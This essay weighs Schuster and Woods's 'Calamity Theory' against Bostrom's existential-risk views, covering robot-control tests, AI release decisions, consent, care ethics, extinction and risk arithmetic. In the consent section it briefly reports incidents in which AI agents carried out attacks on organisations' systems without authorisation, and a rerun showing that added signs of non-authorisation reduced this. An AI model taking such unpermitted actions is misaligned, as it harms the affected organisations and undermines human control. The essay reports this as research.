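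None of these systems has a mortal body, so a machine can evidently do a good deal of varied work without one. But Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour and projects that require interaction with people, where Dreyfus would most expect a machine to struggle. Even office work can depend on knowledge of a particular workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

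Experiments with robots test Dreyfus's claims more directly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

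| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walking to a goal | Every model arrived without moving a package in every navigation episode |
| Toy piano | Most models played the full melody in most episodes |
| Dishwasher | Five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes |
| Laundry | No model finished with a single item in the washing machine |

The models were good at working out an answer and then carrying it out, as with a melody or a sum on an abacus. They were bad at handling plates and clothes, which most people do without thinking. In July 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team similarly found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller already trained to move it. Dreyfus was right about which tasks machines would find hard. His claim that they could never learn them has much less support, and Anthropic's team says newer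 models are substantially better at turning what they see into suitable actions.

These tests measure what a system can do, and a robot could load every dishwasher perfectly without caring whether the plates were clean. So the tests don't address the suggestion that a being without mortality can't share human values. That suggestion matters for safety only if a machine must be mortal to reliably respect people's wishes, and Dreyfus's argument about intelligence doesn't show that it must.

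Schuster and Woods's other example is chess. They ask whether there is still a game if a program always wins. Playing against the program may not be much of a game, but people have kept playing each other since a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

### Companies, states and the first to finish

Schuster and Woods write that no new technology has ever reached everyone equally, and that even if a superintelligence were available to all, that would not mean it had been "democratically made". They say that companies with no duty to the public are doing almost all the near-term work. Woods added on The Good Robot that good technology should reduce inequality, and that by many measures inequality has grown since the rise of the internet.

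Their larger fear comes from Bostrom, who thinks the first group to build a superintelligence might quickly dominate the world. They remark that one might have said the same about nuclear weapons. But that comparison also weakens the prediction, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom expects AI to be different because a machine able to improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to catch up. This is still untested. The two strongest models in Artificial Analysis' robot test came from rival companies, which shows only that nobody had an overwhelming lead in November 2026.

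There is better evidence about who decides whether to release a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This counts against any suggestion that companies will release whatever they can build. But OpenAI set the standards and made the decision itself, and it released a later model in November.

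Outside assessors now see more than they used to, on terms AI companies have agreed to. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wide access to investigate its security incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though the company said in November that it could redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements make it harder for a company to hide bad results, but they don't address Schuster and Woods's complaint that the public has no vote on what the company builds.

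State control would not necessarily satisfy Schuster and Woods either. In a review essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation and perhaps limiting advanced AI to a small set of government-approved researchers. Schuster and Woods object to a related idea that they attribute to Bostrom and others, which is to prevent catastrophe through pervasive surveillance and perhaps a benevolent authoritarian government. They doubt this could stop every dangerous person and think it would create existential risks of its own.

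Schuster and Woods see the same weakness in public ownership. Brassier, whose views on extinction they reject, also defends a "Left Prometheanism" that would use technology to remake human life for social justice. They answer that such technology might escape the control of the collective that built it, and that later generations might be unable to undo what it had done. This is close to Bostrom's fear of machines that nobody can correct, and it applies whoever owns them.

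### Consent as a design requirement

Schuster bases his own proposal on a distinction he drew on The Good Robot between ecological "content" and ecological "form". Content means things, such as solar panels, bicycles, parks, robots and artificial intelligence. Form is how people relate to one another and to those things, including whether they consult each other and ask for consent. He thinks AI will go well if people pay as much attention to form as to content, and if AI itself practises consent and participation and encourages "imaginative critique".

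Schuster's example of bad form is a lecture by a well-known scholar of existential risk, who wanted research into making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. Schuster heard no mention of asking the people who live beside the volcanoes, many of them Indigenous, and he thought they should be the first to guide such a plan.

This offers a partial answer to the problem of conflicting values, because people who disagree about what is good can sometimes agree on how to decide. Schuster didn't explain what a developer should do differently, but an AI agent could, for example, ask before doing anything that affects people other than its user, and accept a refusal. The organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not agreed to anything, and the instructions did not specify which systems the models could touch. When researchers reran part of one incident with added signs that the attack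 was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. A developer could state those permissions from the start, and test whether a model looks for them when they are missing.

Participation would be harder to arrange. A company could consult the people a system will affect before training or releasing it, but they could consent only if they could also refuse. If each of a model's billion users had a veto, every release would be blocked, so someone would have to choose a weaker rule, such as a majority vote or a citizens' assembly. Woods said that many species "have to participate in the project of good technology", but animals can't vote or refuse in words, so in practice people would have to speak for them. Critique is easier to build in, since a system can object to a user's plan or suggest alternatives before carrying it out.

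Schuster's proposal also depends on the research he and Woods credit Bostrom with doing well. Building a machine that reliably accepts a refusal, even when this means abandoning its task, would require solving a large part of the alignment problem.

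## Care, ecology and unequal catastrophe as an alternative

Schuster's emphasis on consent comes from a different idea of what "existential" means. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods say they never found anyone in Bostrom's field discussing the word's older meaning in existential philosophy. That tradition starts from what it is like to live as a particular person who will die.

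A reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective finds this use of existentialism against Bostrom fruitful, but calls the shared word *existential* a coincidence and says the most interesting thing about *Calamity Theory* is "the irony at its heart". If the overlap is a coincidence, Bostrom did nothing wrong by ignoring the older meaning, and the argument against him has to rest on what existentialists said about mortality.

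### Finitude and care

Existentialists distinguish death, a biological event, from mortality, a condition that people have to live with and interpret. A doctor may be able to explain an illness completely, but the patient still has to decide what to do with the time left. Schuster and Woods claim that no outside description can fully replace a person's own experience, though they don't claim that existentialism explains all of reality.

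Some of these philosophers were already thinking about extinction. In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), Søren Kierkegaard imagined human generations replacing each other like leaves in a forest, all bound for oblivion, and looked to Christian faith for rescue. Thirty years later, Friedrich Nietzsche wrote a fable about clever animals who invented knowledge and died when their star cooled. He thought people could still make something of their lives without a higher purpose.

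The link between mortality and care comes from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger argued that people find themselves already in a situation, among other people, where some things matter to them, rather than beginning as isolated minds and then discovering a world of objects. He called this involvement care, which includes concern for the world and other people as well as oneself. Care depends on finitude because someone with limited time, who can lose what they have, can't treat every possibility as equally important.

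Heidegger was also a fascist and an antisemite, and many later readers have used his ideas against his politics. Schuster and Woods add that the human being in his philosophy has no race, sex or parents, and doesn't eat. They prefer to start with Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about life as a woman and as a Black man. Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, described how a white child's fear of him on a train made him see his own body as a frightening object. Everyone is mortal, but some people are in much more danger because of how others judge them. Schuster and Woods also draw on Michel Foucault, who studied how modern states manage populations by improving some lives while neglecting or ending others.

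*Calamity Theory* doesn't assume that care is always good. It quotes the theorist María Puig de la Bellacasa, who says that care can oppress people as well as help them. Governments in Australia and Canada took Indigenous children from their families and called it protection. So an ethics of care also needs a way for people to refuse care, which is one reason consent is so important to Schuster.

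### Would a safer being still care?

Schuster and Woods conclude that Bostrom wants to "de-existentialize" people. If fragility is what makes anything matter, a perfectly secure posthuman would have no reason to care about its long life. They cite the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who thought the idea of a being without anxiety was self-contradictory. They also cite Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who found in an informal poll that many transhumanists had joined the movement in search of a meaningful life. Schuster and Woods think these people are trying to satisfy an existential need by escaping the condition that creates it.

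This is a good argument against perfect security, but no technology could provide that. Someone who lived for a thousand years could still lose a friend or die in an accident, and would still have to choose between projects. Not all care comes from fear of one's own death, either, since a mother who could not die would still worry about a sick child who might.

Medicine has already made people much less fragile, with no obvious loss of care. Schuster and Woods accept this kind of help, since they say technology and practices of care together made recent catastrophes easier to survive. They therefore need to explain when protecting people from danger starts to remove something essential to them.

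### Brassier's question

Ray Brassier, whose views on extinction and technology they also dispute, challenges them on this point. He asks what is "reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death" as facts that nobody can change. Critics of human engineering often say that a good life depends on a "fragile equilibrium" between what people are given and what they make of it. Brassier sees no reason why people shouldn't change what they are given, and he doesn't think suffering is valuable just because humans have always suffered. People already depend on machines and other tools, so he thinks they should redesign their condition more rationally and fairly.

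Schuster and Woods agree with Brassier that nature need not remain pristine and that human life has never been independent of tools, language or the microbes inside the body. But they deny that everything should be open to redesign just because no sacred balance forbids it. They also argue that Brassier's nihilism undermines his own position. If the universe has no purpose, people have no obligation to pursue reason either, so they have no duty to rebuild themselves to meet reason's standards.

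That makes redesign optional but not wrong. Someone with a painful inherited disease can want a cure without having a cosmic duty to seek one. *Calamity Theory* has a better answer in the rule it also takes from Jonas, against changes that later generations can't undo. That rule would allow a treatment that patients can refuse or stop.

The rule is still harder to apply than it looks, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. For example, a person may die while others debate a treatment. The rule works best against sweeping changes to the whole species, which are the changes Schuster and Woods fear most.

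### Kinship without rescue

Schuster and Woods call their alternative existential ecology, an ethics based on the precariousness that humans share with other species and their environments. They take much of it from the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, whose *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011) grew out of work on reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia. Rose proposed an "ecological existentialism" in which history has no final goal and no outside power will rescue anyone. In her view, people do have a "kinship of becoming" with the other living things whose places and histories they share.

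Rose's view extends Heidegger's idea that people exist with others from the beginning. A forest that loses the animals that spread its seeds will change for every other species living there, including people. Rose also allows for humans to change, as long as they don't expect this to free them from dependence on other life. Schuster and Woods note that this way of living is available now and doesn't need "trillion-dollar technological industries".

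Calamity Theory borrows a similar idea from the philosopher Frédéric Neyrat, who describes the Earth as a "traject", an event that began 4.54 billion years ago and will end several billion years from now. On this view, the Earth is not a machine that engineers could take apart and rebuild, and people who settled other planets would continue its history elsewhere.

Kinship gives people a reason to care about other species, but not a way to decide what to do when interests conflict. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and wiping out the mosquitoes that carry it might save many of them. Rose speaks of the hazards of living with other species as well as the joys, but a health minister would still have to decide whether to accept this hazard.

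### Worlds that have already ended

Bostrom mostly looks for catastrophes in the future, while Schuster and Woods see many that have already begun. They write that the COVID-19 pandemic and the growing miseries of global heating would not count as properly existential for Bostrom. In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, Schuster points to people whose lives are under regular threat from racist and colonial policies. He also says Bostrom was right to call for urgent study of existential risks, including speculative ones.

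Mark Bould begins his *American Literary History* review, *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory* (2023), with the same kind of present danger. He lists rising temperatures, exhausted soil, acidifying oceans and continuing mass extinction, and says that spending on borders and armies far exceeds spending on climate change. The book's publicity quotes the *ALH Online Review*, which called the book "slender but essential".

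On The Good Robot, Schuster cited the Ojibwe activist Winona LaDuke, who argues that every animal extinction also involves the oppression of people. The near-extinction of the North American bison is a clear example. Hunters reduced the herds from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand in the nineteenth century, and the Indigenous nations of the Plains lost their main source of food. LaDuke's argument is much more plausible for the colonial period, when the same settlers often took both the land and the animals, than for extinctions in general. It can't be true of all of them, because most happened before humans existed.

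Woods cited the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that settlers now worry so much about an apocalypse. Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples have been living through one for centuries because of colonialism. A defender of Bostrom could rightly answer that only the end of everyone's world removes every chance of recovery. Whyte can accept this, because he is correcting the assumption that nobody has yet experienced the end of a world. Survivors of colonialism know how institutions, languages and food supplies collapse and how people carry on afterwards, so planners for future disasters could learn from them.

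In *What Is Extinction?*, Schuster (2023) studied actual extinctions as events that involve human choices. Its subjects include photographs of the last animals of their species, attempts to bring back lost species, and Nazi efforts to divide animals and landscapes into Germanic and non-Germanic. According to Copuroglu, the book's main idea is that extinction is more than a population reaching zero.

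This history includes the story of Ishi, a man in California who became known as "the last wild Indian in North America". Settlers had killed most of his people, the Yahi, in the decades after the gold rush, and a few survivors hid in the hills. In 1911 he appeared alone near the town of Oroville. Anthropologists took him to live in a museum in San Francisco, where he showed visitors how he made arrowheads. He never told them his name, and "Ishi" means "man" in his language. He died of tuberculosis in 1916.

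A population count would show the Yahi falling to one person and then to none, but it would leave out the killings. The label "last wild Indian" hid them too, by making the end of the Yahi sound like something that had simply happened to them. The label also gave a false impression of California, where thousands of other Indigenous people were still alive. Colonisers who describe a people as vanishing can more easily treat its land as empty. Population counts are still useful to conservationists, who need to know how many animals remain, but the Yahi case shows why Schuster wants historians and the affected communities to help define what an extinction is.

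### Consent beside a volcano

Schuster's practical proposals concern how people make decisions. In his essay for CAPAS, he recommended fresh water for all and fair sharing of burdens and benefits, besides consent. He also wants people to have enough time to take part without exhaustion. On the podcast, he said that capitalism adds to existential risk by keeping people in economic danger.

His example of the lecture on setting off volcanoes to cool the climate is a useful test of these ideas. A large eruption cools the Earth by sending sulphur high into the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, average temperatures temporarily fell by about half a degree. The eruption also drove thousands of Aeta, the Indigenous people of the mountain, from their homes.

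Suppose a government could cause such an eruption. A planner who only weighed total harms against total benefits might decide that slightly cooler weather for billions of people was worth the loss of several thousand homes. The planner would count the losses of the people on the mountain as part of the harm. Schuster would have those people help decide whether to consider the plan at all. They might know of dangers the planner had missed, or set conditions, such as new land paid for by the countries that gained most.

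Schuster doesn't say whether these people could stop the plan. A veto might let one community block relief for people dying in heatwaves elsewhere, who never consented to global warming, but without one the government might hear objections and go ahead anyway. An eruption could also change rainfall in distant countries, so almost everyone would have some claim to a say. Consultation would make the decision fairer, but somebody would still have to settle these conflicts.

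Schuster said he was astonished by how little existential risk researchers mention consultation and cooperation. They have not ignored the subject, however. Bostrom, writing with Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, described a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning people can each take some action alone. The one who is most mistaken about its benefits may act even if all the others hold back. If ten governments could each trigger an eruption that would do more harm than good, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one would go ahead is

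1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone in this way. The principle addresses disagreement among those with the power to act, whereas Schuster is mainly concerned about people who lack that power. The families on the mountain could still lose their homes if all ten governments agreed.

### People who refuse to share

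Consent offers the least protection against someone who doesn't care about it. A person who wanted to release an engineered virus would not consult the victims, and one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Schuster and Woods "readily admit" that existential thought alone will not stop natural or human-made catastrophes. They suggest that the only real way to reduce existential risk may be to convince everyone to share the planet, but that plan fails if a single laboratory worker refuses.

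Care could still do a lot to limit the damage. People are more likely to report an illness early if they trust their doctors, and to stay at home if they can afford to miss work. Rich countries could share vaccines instead of hoarding them. These measures might keep an outbreak from becoming a global disaster, but governments would also need enforceable controls on dangerous materials to prevent the release.

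A reckless AI developer presents a slightly different problem, because it may want to avoid disaster and still fear that a rival will build the technology first. Schuster and Woods say of all-out war that the only way to win is not to play, and they want collective decision-making to reward those who stay out. The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Each company would find it easier to slow down if it knew the others had slowed down too, but it would need inspectors to confirm that they had.

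Schuster and Woods think this may eventually require "a kind of planetary government", though they say people still have to invent its form. On The Good Robot, Schuster said there would be several forms and that the United Nations alone would not be enough. He and Woods prefer such political change to the "moral bioenhancement" that the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have suggested, particularly for men. But a planetary government able to stop every dangerous laboratory would need extensive powers of inspection, and Schuster and Woods distrust pervasive surveillance. They don't say how much monitoring they would accept. Public control over the inspectors would make monitoring less objectionable, but there would still be a trade-off between privacy and safety.

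### Setting priorities

Schuster and Woods would keep calculation as a tool, but they don't explain how to choose between, say, clean water for a town today and research that slightly lowers the chance of extinction. Their preference for a medium-length timescale, such as 100,000 years, can at least go into Bostrom's own sum. He valued a cut in extinction risk of one millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives. If everything else stays the same, the value depends on who counts:

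| Who counts | Number of lives | Value of the same cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone over the next billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |
| Everyone over the next 100,000 years | 10¹² | 10,000 lives |
| The 8 billion people alive now | 8 × 10⁹ | 80 lives |

The shorter timescale makes the result ten thousand times smaller, but a barely detectable reduction in risk still outweighs saving a small town. Counting only living people makes a much bigger difference. A tiny reduction in risk would then rarely outweigh a famine, although a cut of one percentage point would still be worth 80 million lives. Someone who cared only about people alive today would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone.

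None of these totals reflects who already faces the most danger, which is Schuster and Woods's main concern. A government could give those people extra weight, for example by choosing the project in a town without clean water when two projects would save about the same number of lives. But it would have to decide how much extra weight to give, and Schuster and Woods offer no figure or procedure for that.
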